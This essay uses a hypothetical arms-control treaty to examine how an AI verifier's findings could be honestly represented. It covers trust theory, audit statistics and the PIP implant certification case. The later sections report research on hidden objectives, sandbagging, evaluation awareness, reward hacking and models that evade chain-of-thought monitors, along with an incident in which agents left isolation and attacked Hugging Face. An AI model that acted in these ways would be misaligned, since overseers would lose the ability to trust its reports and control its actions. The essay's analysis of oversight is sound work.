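Two rivals of similar strength could each supply engineers to audit an AI verifier, but many members of a wider treaty could not. SIPRI reports that 53 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 members have not submitted any yearly declarations since 2020, and attributes such gaps less to political resistance than to a lack of staff and administrative capacity. A state without the staff to file a declaration could not send engineers to audit an AI, so it would have to rely on an ally's specialist and would still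 be trusting a person.

### An AI that speaks for itself

Governments already let AI speak for them on minor matters. Australia's defence department has a public assistant that answers questions about its export control law. According to SIPRI, the website and user guide state that its answers may be inaccurate or incomplete and cannot replace legal advice. The department lets the assistant represent it without vouching for its answers, but a commission could hardly do the same with an accusation of making biological weapons.

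If the verifier presented its own findings, this would not be facework in Giddens's strict sense, which requires people to be physically present with each other. Unlike a steward's calm, the verifier's would not be even weak evidence that all was well, because its engineers would have trained it to sound calm and it would sound just as calm when it was wrong.

People could still learn something about the commission from how the AI behaves. Kroeger thought trust passes to an organisation only if a representative's conduct seems typical of it. A trained AI meets that condition better than any employee. If it volunteered that it had misjudged ten of 200 planted cases, Brenia could infer that the commission was willing to let the number be known. But the AI could not supply the improvised conduct that signals an individual's own commitment.

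People may still respond to it as a person. Bareis calls AI a "quasi-other" and recalls ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that turned people's statements into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Its users confided in it, which astonished its inventor. Bareis concludes that simulated motives are enough to raise expectations of trust, so people can also feel betrayed. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as trust. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) argues that some prominent objections to using the word for non-agents are indecisive, and that a narrow definition would also limit our ability to distrust them. A Brenian minister who said she distrusted the verifier would probably mean more than that it made errors.

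Two recent studies suggest that trust in an AI verifier would not depend mainly on its charm. *GROW* (2026) reports that students came to trust an AI coach over time, less because of its warm language than because it followed up consistently on their goals and was clear about its role and limits. Experts who used the sustainability chatbot in *SpheriCity* (2026) did not trust its answers just because they were fluent, and treated them as starting points to check. Neither AI accused its users of anything, as a verifier might, so the results may not carry over. If they do, the verifier would do better to state plainly that it had no images from inside the plant than to be friendly about it.

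Goffman's distinction between front stage and backstage also applies differently to an AI. A delegate can run into a spokeswoman in the corridor and notice that she seems worried. Knowles and Richards, following Kroeger, stress that observers read such unintended signals. Delegates could not meet an AI informally. An AI's backstage consists of the training records, the computation and any standing instructions from the commission, such as an order never to mention the error rate. Delegates would see no trace of that order in the conversation. The arrangement that Shumailov and colleagues propose would help, because both states would agree on the instructions in advance and could confirm that the model was running with them.

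In one respect, outsiders can examine an AI's judgment more closely than a person's. Brenia's delegate could ask the AI to judge the case again without the satellite image of the fence, then without the tank orders, and so on through a thousand variations, to see which changes affected the figure. No spokeswoman would put up with that many requests. But a guilty Brenia could use the same access to test excuses until one worked, so the commission would have to log the questions and probably limit them.

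A talking verifier could also tell Aldova one thing and Brenia another, without either finding out. The commission could prevent this by sharing every conversation with both sides, but then delegates would stop asking frank questions.

### Which arrangement suits which audience

The technical agencies would gain most from having their own specialists inside. They would want to talk to engineers, and a spokeswoman would get in the way. Aldova's prime minister would usually hear the finding from her own adviser, whose confidence in it would come from those specialists, so she would benefit indirectly from the same arrangement.

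Negotiators would care most about the institution, since they would be defining the auditors' powers. So would the public, because, as Knowles and Richards argue, it cannot check anything else. Citizens might also notice if Brenia's own specialists conceded that the verifier had worked properly, which would impress them more than any presentation.

Legislators have the strongest claim to a human representative they can meet, because they hold hearings, and a hearing needs a witness who can be punished for lying. The AI could answer their technical questions at length, but perjury would have no consequences that mattered to it. The chief auditor might be a better witness than a spokeswoman, because she could describe what she had examined and what she had the power to stop.

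If Brenia were innocent, it would need the right to reply and someone with the authority to correct the finding, and its plant managers would need a visitor who understood their work. If Brenia were guilty, it would attack any arrangement, and it would find a person easier to attack than a procedure.

After five years of testing the verifier with planted cases, Aldova's analysts might rely on it much as people rely on money, and no longer care who spoke for it. But the legislators would not have run the tests and would be relying on the analysts' word, so the verifier would still have human representatives, who would now be Aldovan officials.

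### Too many findings, and pressure on people

Suppose the verifier screens 50,000 shipping records a day and flags one in a hundred. If an analyst spent half an hour on each of the 500 flags, the commission would need 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. With ten times the traffic, it would need more than 300 people. At some point the commission would have to leave most flags unreviewed by humans.

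The final human decision could exist in name only. SIPRI describes a South Korean system that helps with the initial classification of large quantities of nuclear items, and insists that with such tools a licensing official must review the recommendations and make the final decision. But Bareis cites an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which human oversight failed to counter people's overconfidence in corrupted algorithms and turned the overseers into "zombies in the loop". An analyst who approved 500 flags a day would be at some risk of this. It would be more honest to let the software handle routine queries between customs offices, with people checking a random sample of them and deciding the few cases that might become accusations.

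Speed raises a similar problem, because Aldova might have to act on signs of an attack before anyone had reviewed the verifier's finding. The treaty could specify in advance which actions an unreviewed finding could trigger. It could reasonably allow moving vaccines out of storage, since Aldova could move them back, but not a public accusation, which no one can completely withdraw.

People are also easier to corrupt than software. A state prepared to spend billions on defeating verification could easily bribe a presenter or threaten her family, and it would gain more by doing so the more the verdict depended on her word. Relying on a single presenter is therefore the most vulnerable arrangement. The commission could rotate its presenters and have an Aldovan and a Brenian appear together. It could also give them no influence over the finding, so that corrupting them would affect only how it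 was presented. An AI that spoke for itself could not be threatened through a family, but its engineers could, and a corrupted engineer could do far more harm than a corrupted presenter without anyone noticing.

Each state's own specialists would be harder for the rival to corrupt, since they would answer to their own security services. The pressure on them would come from their own government. An Aldovan government that wanted an excuse to rearm could let its specialists know which conclusion it hoped for, and they might fear for their careers if they reached a different one. The Brenian specialists beside them would see the same records and could object, but Aldova would be least inclined to believe them.

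## What a representative could truthfully say about an AI verifier

The commission's representative, whether a spokeswoman or its chief auditor, could make some claims about the verifier with much more confidence than others. She could be nearly certain which software was running, fairly sure that the staff had followed the agreed procedures, and somewhat less sure what records the verifier had received. She could know exactly how it had scored on planted violations, but it would be harder to know what the score meant. She could know very little about how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of cheating, and even less about whether it had a hidden loyalty to one side.

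### What she could check or witness

Both governments would keep a digital fingerprint of the version they had approved, and an engineer from each could compute it again on the commission's machine. The fingerprint should also cover the verifier's standing instructions, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions. The engineers would also have to authenticate the machine, a problem that warhead inspectors have not solved. If they could, the spokeswoman might say, "This morning an engineer from each country confirmed that this is the version both governments approved on 3 March." This check would not show whether the approved version worked well.

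She could vouch for procedures partly because she might have witnessed them. Suppose the treaty requires two analysts to review each finding separately and gives Brenia ten days to reply. The chief auditor would keep signed records of each step. The spokeswoman could then say, "Brenia received the evidence on 4 May and replied on the 12th. Two analysts reviewed the finding separately, and I have read both reviews."

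The spokeswoman would find it harder to vouch for steps she knows about only from a colleague. In the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several flaws. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, and the two groups said they had not verified the fixes. If the commission's engineers told the spokeswoman that they had corrected a fault, she could likewise say that they had told her so and that she had not verified it.

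Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article about how states might monitor each other's AI training, would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. If the commission did the same for every file it received, its spokeswoman could truthfully say, "We received 41,200 shipping records from Brenia, and none has changed since." She could not say from the log that the records were accurate or that Brenia had sent all of them. Export records held by other countries' customs services would reveal some of the gaps.

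### Three hundred planted violations

If the commission mixed planted violations into the verifier's ordinary work, the testers would hold the list of cases, and analysts from both governments could check the score.

A verifier that catches all 300 planted violations could still have a miss rate above zero. One that missed one violation in 1,000 would pass this test about three times in four. If the verifier misses a fraction *p* of violations, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.00994, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is just under 1 per cent. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 tests, it gives 1 per cent. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

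The spokeswoman could therefore say, "It caught all 300 violations that our testers planted. A verifier that missed one in a hundred violations like these would catch all 300 only about one time in 20." She should not shorten this to "It is 99 per cent accurate", partly because accuracy also depends on how often the verifier raises false alarms, and the testers would need a separate set of innocent cases to measure that.

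The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases are independent tests. If the testers wrote ten cases and made 30 versions of each by changing names and dates, the verifier might treat all the versions of a case alike. The testers would then effectively have run only ten tests, and the upper bound would be 26 per cent. They would also have to disclose how many versions of the software they had tried. A version that misses one violation in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If the engineers submitted 20 such versions and their results were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would get a perfect score.

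The 85 per cent figure for Brenia's vaccine plant depends on an assumption about how common violations are. Suppose the engineers tuned the verifier on test cases, half of which were violations, and that when it reported 85 per cent, it was right 85 times in 100. Evidence that produces this figure is then 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from a violation as from an innocent plant. But presumably fewer than half of real plants are making weapons. If one in 100 is, the odds of a violation before anyone looks at the evidence are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 5.7 gives a probability of about 5 per cent. If one in ten is, the same evidence gives 39 per cent.

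Nobody knows the real proportion, so the spokeswoman could not truthfully say there was an 85 per cent chance of a breach unless the commission could defend its assumption. She could say that the evidence was about six times as likely if the plant was violating the treaty as if it was innocent. Each government could then combine this with what it already believed about Brenia, though newspapers would probably still report the 85 per cent figure.

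### Cheating that nobody planted

The rule of three works if the violations the verifier will meet and the planted ones are, in effect, random draws from the same pool. A state that wants to cheat does not choose its method at random. Suppose there are 100 ways to break the treaty, and the verifier always catches 99 of them and never catches the other. Testers who picked methods at random would estimate a miss rate of about 1 per cent, which would be right for a cheat who also picked at random. But a cheat who knew the weak spot would escape every time.

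A second group of testers, who had not seen the original cases, could invent new kinds of violation. If they invented 20 kinds and the verifier missed two, the upper bound on the share of new kinds it misses would be 28 per cent. The spokeswoman could say, "Last year our testers invented 20 new kinds of violation, and the verifier missed two. We don't know how it would do against a method that none of us has thought of."

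Legislators would want to know which kinds of violation the testers had planted, but a published list would also help a cheat. Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust or have cleared. It would agree in advance on what a cheat might try, keep its methods secret, and publish its conclusions with their margins of uncertainty. The spokeswoman would then be vouching for a summary of tests she had not seen, and she should say so.

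### Three inspections or seven

How much a year without findings should reassure Aldova depends on how likely the verifier is to miss cheating. Suppose Aldova thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Brenia is cheating, and the verifier wrongly accuses 5 per cent of innocent states. If the verifier would miss Brenia's method 1 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If it would miss the method half the time, the chance falls only to 5.5 per cent. Aldova would not know which figure applied, because that would depend on the method Brenia chose.

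The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Inspections could reassure one side, but they also gave it a chance to spy. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that had required such inspections.

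Suppose, to illustrate the dispute, that a country had 100 ambiguous tremors a year and that ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find at least one test 27 per cent of the time with three visits and 53 per cent of the time with seven. Good seismology would improve both figures, but no calculation could show whether a 53 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to deter cheating, or whether a government could accept 27 per cent. Daley points out that neither number of visits came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

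Political opponents can exploit the uncertainty that remains. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a state hiding a test, and insisted that any remaining chance of a hidden test ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide one and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard to use. An Aldovan politician who wanted to leave the treaty could use the 28 per cent bound on new kinds of violation in the same way as the test ban's opponents.

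The spokeswoman could tell Aldova's parliament what the commission would probably have caught. If asked whether this was good enough, she would have to say that was for parliament to decide. She might find this hard to say on television, where it would sound evasive.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A matching fingerprint would not reveal a bias that an engineer had trained into the verifier before the governments approved it. Testers could submit every planted case twice, changing only the country, and compare the results. This would expose a crude bias, but perhaps not one that affected only rare cases.

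Researchers have measured how well auditors find hidden objectives in AI models by planting them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, which the team that failed did not have.

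*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models, which were also trained not to confess. One kind was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what Brenia would fear from an Aldovan engineer. An AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. By this generous standard, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The success rate also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51 per cent for the easiest group and 22 per cent for the hardest.

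A treaty verifier's rates might be higher or lower than those. The auditor was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might do better. But the researchers had added each behaviour through a short period of extra training, which may have made it easier to find than one that had developed gradually. They also planted a behaviour in every model, so the experiment cannot show how often the auditor would have wrongly flagged a model without one.

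In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a British government team asked auditors to find out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. After 160 hours, the auditors had identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three innocent models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer statistical guarantees because they tested only ten models, including those in a trial round, with a single team of auditors.

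So when auditors find nothing, Brenia should lower its suspicion only a little. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the verifier has a hidden loyalty, and that the auditors would never accuse an innocent system. If they would find a real loyalty 58 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to 2.2 per cent. If they would find it 22 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to 3.9 per cent. Repeating the audit would help less than one might hope, because auditors who use the same methods are likely to miss the same things.

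The best evidence would be the training records and the auditors' notes, and each state's specialists could have both. A representative might say, "Auditors from both countries read the training records and looked for a hidden loyalty. They found none, but in experiments auditors often miss what researchers have planted." She could not truthfully say that the verifier was neutral.

### Models that recognise a test

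Audits and planted cases also rely on the verifier behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. Some AI models can tell the difference, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that this sometimes lets a model adjust its answers to appear less dangerous. OpenAI researchers write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour.

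The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release in February 2026. The results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model. The model mentioned that it was in an evaluation in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 50 per cent for guessing. When shown a single interaction from an evaluation, it recognised it as one 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's own tests also found that the model often recognised an evaluation without mentioning it.

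If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The trade publication Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed less often, or noticed just as often and mentioned it less.

A model that suspects it is being tested may look worse than it does in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent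 of real ones. A model succeeded 61 per cent of the time when it guessed correctly what the test was measuring, but only 23 per cent of the time when it assumed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

If the verifier recognised planted cases, it might be more careful with them than with real ones, and the 1 per cent bound would be too optimistic. It might also misread a test's purpose and do worse than it would at work. OpenAI finds that each generation of its models is better at noticing artificial data, so cases that fooled one version of the verifier might not fool the next. The commission could borrow the British institute's method and ask the verifier which of two cases was planted. If it did no better than chance, the spokeswoman could report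 that along with its score, but if it picked the planted case 80 per cent of the time, she would have to add a warning.

### Evaluators who would not give a verdict

Outside evaluators of current models have faced the same choice as the spokeswoman, and some have said very little. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little more without long further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. It stated in Anthropic's report that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims are the ones its makers intended.

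The British institute reported that it found no attempts by the same model to sabotage safety research in three working days of testing on a limited number of scenarios. It added that a model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it, and that awareness of being tested complicated the results.

METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. It was about 11 hours (range 5 to 40) when METR counted them as failures and 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) when METR left them out. Counting them as successes gave more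 than 270 hours, which is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. It still judged, based partly on the model's scores in other tests and on the long-term trend, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The commission could do the same for a finding that depended on one disputed assumption. If the verifier put the probability of a breach at 85 per cent when it counted the new fence and 40 per cent when it did not, the spokeswoman should give both figures.

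METR also disclosed that OpenAI's staff had to review and approve its report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, and didn't change its conclusions because of it. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Brenia could have a similar right over anything that drew on its vaccine makers' secrets. If so, the spokeswoman should begin by saying so.

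A better result in a later test might not be good news. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Brenia's specialists would have the same problem if one version of the verifier showed a slight bias and the next showed none, since the engineers might have removed the bias or only made it harder to see.

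An evaluator can sometimes learn more by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, but this too may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, but still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

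If the verifier were a model of this kind, the spokeswoman could truthfully describe a page about the vaccine plant as the reasoning the model wrote down, but not as the reason it reached its finding, because the written reasoning might leave out what actually determined the finding.

Evaluators who are present while a company trains a model can learn more than those who see only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late tests miss risks that arise during development, that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models may notice late tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert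 the people overseeing them, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the arrangement but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised evaluators the same access as employees, and that the arrangement fell short of this.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what conditions it had worked under and what it had been unable to do. The commission's spokeswoman would need the same right in her contract. Otherwise, she might have to present a clean audit without mentioning that the auditors had never seen the training records.

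### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have standard ways to say how sure they are. An auditor who examines a company's annual accounts gives "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. She tests records, checks balances with outsiders such as banks, and states a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. For a quicker review, such as one of half-year figures, she gives "limited assurance". She mostly asks questions and looks for unusual figures, then reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. If she cannot gather enough evidence for an opinion, she issues a "disclaimer of opinion", which states that she is not giving one.

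The grade therefore depends on both what the auditor found and how much work she did. The commission's auditors could aim for reasonable assurance that the approved version was running, that the staff had followed the procedures and that the test score was correct. They could probably give only limited assurance that Brenia's records were complete, based on comparisons with its trading partners' figures. They might not be able to give even limited assurance about unfamiliar cheating or hidden loyalties. Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 was in effect a disclaimer of opinion.

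AI companies already make claims of different strengths. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage and lists several of the company's claims. One is that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, which resembles limited assurance. A much bolder claim is that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of this kind. The first claim depends on the second, because finding no evidence would mean very little if the model could easily have hidden its goals.

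The comparison with accountancy is imperfect because accountants can check a company's figures against detailed standards set before the audit, and they have learned from many past frauds what tends to go wrong. Nobody has yet caught a treaty verifier with a hidden loyalty. An auditor of the verifier could use terms such as "limited assurance" without comparable experience behind them, and legislators might assume that she had followed an established method. Many would also see little difference between "We found no hidden loyalty" and "It has no hidden loyalty." The spokeswoman would do better to give the grade of assurance and then explain in a sentence what the auditors had done and how often such audits fail.

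The treaty could specify what level of assurance each decision required. Limited assurance might be enough for a step that Aldova could reverse, such as moving its vaccines. The commission should need reasonable assurance that the vaccine plant was making a weapon before it publicly accused Brenia. No score on planted cases could provide that assurance, but inspectors who had been inside the plant might.

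## What makes a representative's assurance worth believing

Suppose the commission's chief auditor tells Aldova's parliament that her team searched the AI verifier for a hidden loyalty and found none. How much the legislators should believe her depends on what she would have said if the team had found one. If she would have said the same thing, her assurance gives them no evidence about the verifier.

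### Calm and silence

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 verifiers are sound and 300 have a serious flaw. A legislator who knows nothing else should be 70 per cent confident that any one of them is sound. The spokeswomen for 95 per cent of the sound verifiers appear calm in public, as do those for 90 per cent of the flawed ones, because staying calm is part of the job and they often don't know about the flaw. Calm spokeswomen therefore represent 665 sound verifiers and 270 flawed ones, so seeing one should raise the legislator's confidence only to 71 per cent.

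Now suppose that each verifier also has an auditor who reports 80 per cent of real flaws and never invents one. She is silent about all 700 sound systems and about 60 of the flawed ones, whose flaws she misses or keeps quiet about. When she is silent, the chance that the system is sound is therefore 700 in 760, or 92 per cent. The legislator learns far more from her silence than from the demeanour that Giddens stressed.

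The auditor will report a flaw only if she finds it and is willing and able to tell people. If she is perfectly honest but would find only one flaw in ten, because nobody showed her the training records, her silence raises his confidence only to 72 per cent. If she would find nine in ten but the commission's director would block half her reports, his confidence rises to 81 per cent. A legislator will overrate the first auditor if he considers only her honesty, and the second if he considers only her expertise.

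### The certificate for PIP breast implants

Between 2001 and 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had cleared for use in people. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* (2021), up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received the implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

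The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP in its role as PIP's "notified body", a private organisation that a European government authorises to assess makers of medical devices. Its approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on the implants. The mark signifies that a product meets European requirements. But TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the finished implants. PIP gave the auditors design files, batch files and manufacturing instructions that all named the approved gel, and hid all evidence of another gel.

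Surgeons took the mark to mean more than that. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes a representative of Italian aesthetic doctors who said they "were tricked by a product that carried the CE label". Medical Xpress (2018) quotes a lawyer for Venezuelan patients on "those who certified the products going into their bodies". He was arguing a case, but patients could hardly have been expected to know that certifying an implant maker did not involve testing its implants.

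PIP would have shown the auditors the same files whichever gel it used, so the certificate gave patients little evidence about which gel was in their implants.

The French courts took more than a decade to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have done more. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, annulled that decision in 2018. The Paris appeal court held the company liable in 2021 but, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

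In a parallel case the same year, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others whose documents did not establish that they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The judges said the company should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants PIP made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). An AI verifier that compared purchases with output, as Aldova and Brenia's does with fermentation tanks, would probably have caught PIP.

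TÜV Rheinland's defence relied partly on a 2017 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But the court added that a notified body must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a device may not comply, as Wery (2017) explains in *Dispositif médical non conforme*. TÜV Rheinland's 2023 statement cites the first part of the ruling and omits the second. A spokeswoman could mislead Aldova's parliament by a similar omission without saying anything false.

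In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that the certifier TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance", although it overturned parts of the lower courts' rulings and sent the case to Lyon. According to the company's *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain rejected claims too. French criminal courts treated the company as one of PIP's victims. The judges thus disagreed about how thoroughly a certifier must check, a question a treaty could settle in advance.

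### Well-placed trust

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, published as *A Question of Trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. In a 2013 TED talk she called simply wanting more trust a stupid aim, so she would not have wanted the surgeons to trust the CE mark more.

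O'Neill says that people judge trustworthiness by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Aldova's legislators might trust the chief auditor to describe her audit honestly, but not to judge whether the software could recognise anthrax production. To make such distinctions they need evidence they can use. O'Neill doubts that publishing a great deal of information provides it, and a legislator could do very little with a million pages of training records.

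Giddens, by contrast, described how representatives keep people's trust whether or not the system deserves it. His closed backstage is still partly compatible with O'Neill's argument, because she objects to deception much more than to secrecy. Just as a surgeon can shut the theatre door without deceiving anyone, the commission could keep its list of planted violations secret, provided that it said it was doing so and that someone who would speak up about problems had seen the list.

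Giddens and O'Neill conflict over concealed mistakes. If patients trust a hospital more because it hides its errors, as Giddens thought, O'Neill's argument implies that some of that trust is misplaced. A defender of concealment could reply that people overreact to errors. A patient who hears about one botched operation might lose well-placed trust in a hospital and avoid it, even though it is safer than any alternative. This is a serious worry, because in the police surveys bad encounters often lowered people's confidence more than good ones raised it.

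But the hospital could publish its error rate beside those of other hospitals, so that patients could see it was safer. Concealing errors protects a bad hospital just as much as a good one, so patients who know that hospitals do this learn nothing from hearing of no errors. The commission should therefore publish the verifier's mistakes and accept that it would lose some support, even if the verifier were good. Some of the backstage is hidden even from insiders, such as why the model settled on 85 per cent. They could not have noticed a problem there, so their silence is not evidence that there was none.

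### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents began exchanging messages during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report is a rare public account of what people in the position of the commission's auditors could and could not see.

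Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first planned to have them on its premises for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in all. They talked to nine researchers in some depth and received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning.

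The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

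The investigators first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The commission's auditors could test Brenia's records the same way, by choosing shipments at random from other countries' customs data and checking that Brenia had declared them.

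The investigators could not read everything, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. An auditor who used one AI to check another would have to give Aldova's parliament a similar warning.

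### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies.

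Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms give METR more freedom than the companies first wanted, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

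Apollo Research's four-month pilot is one of four agreements that OpenAI signed with evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

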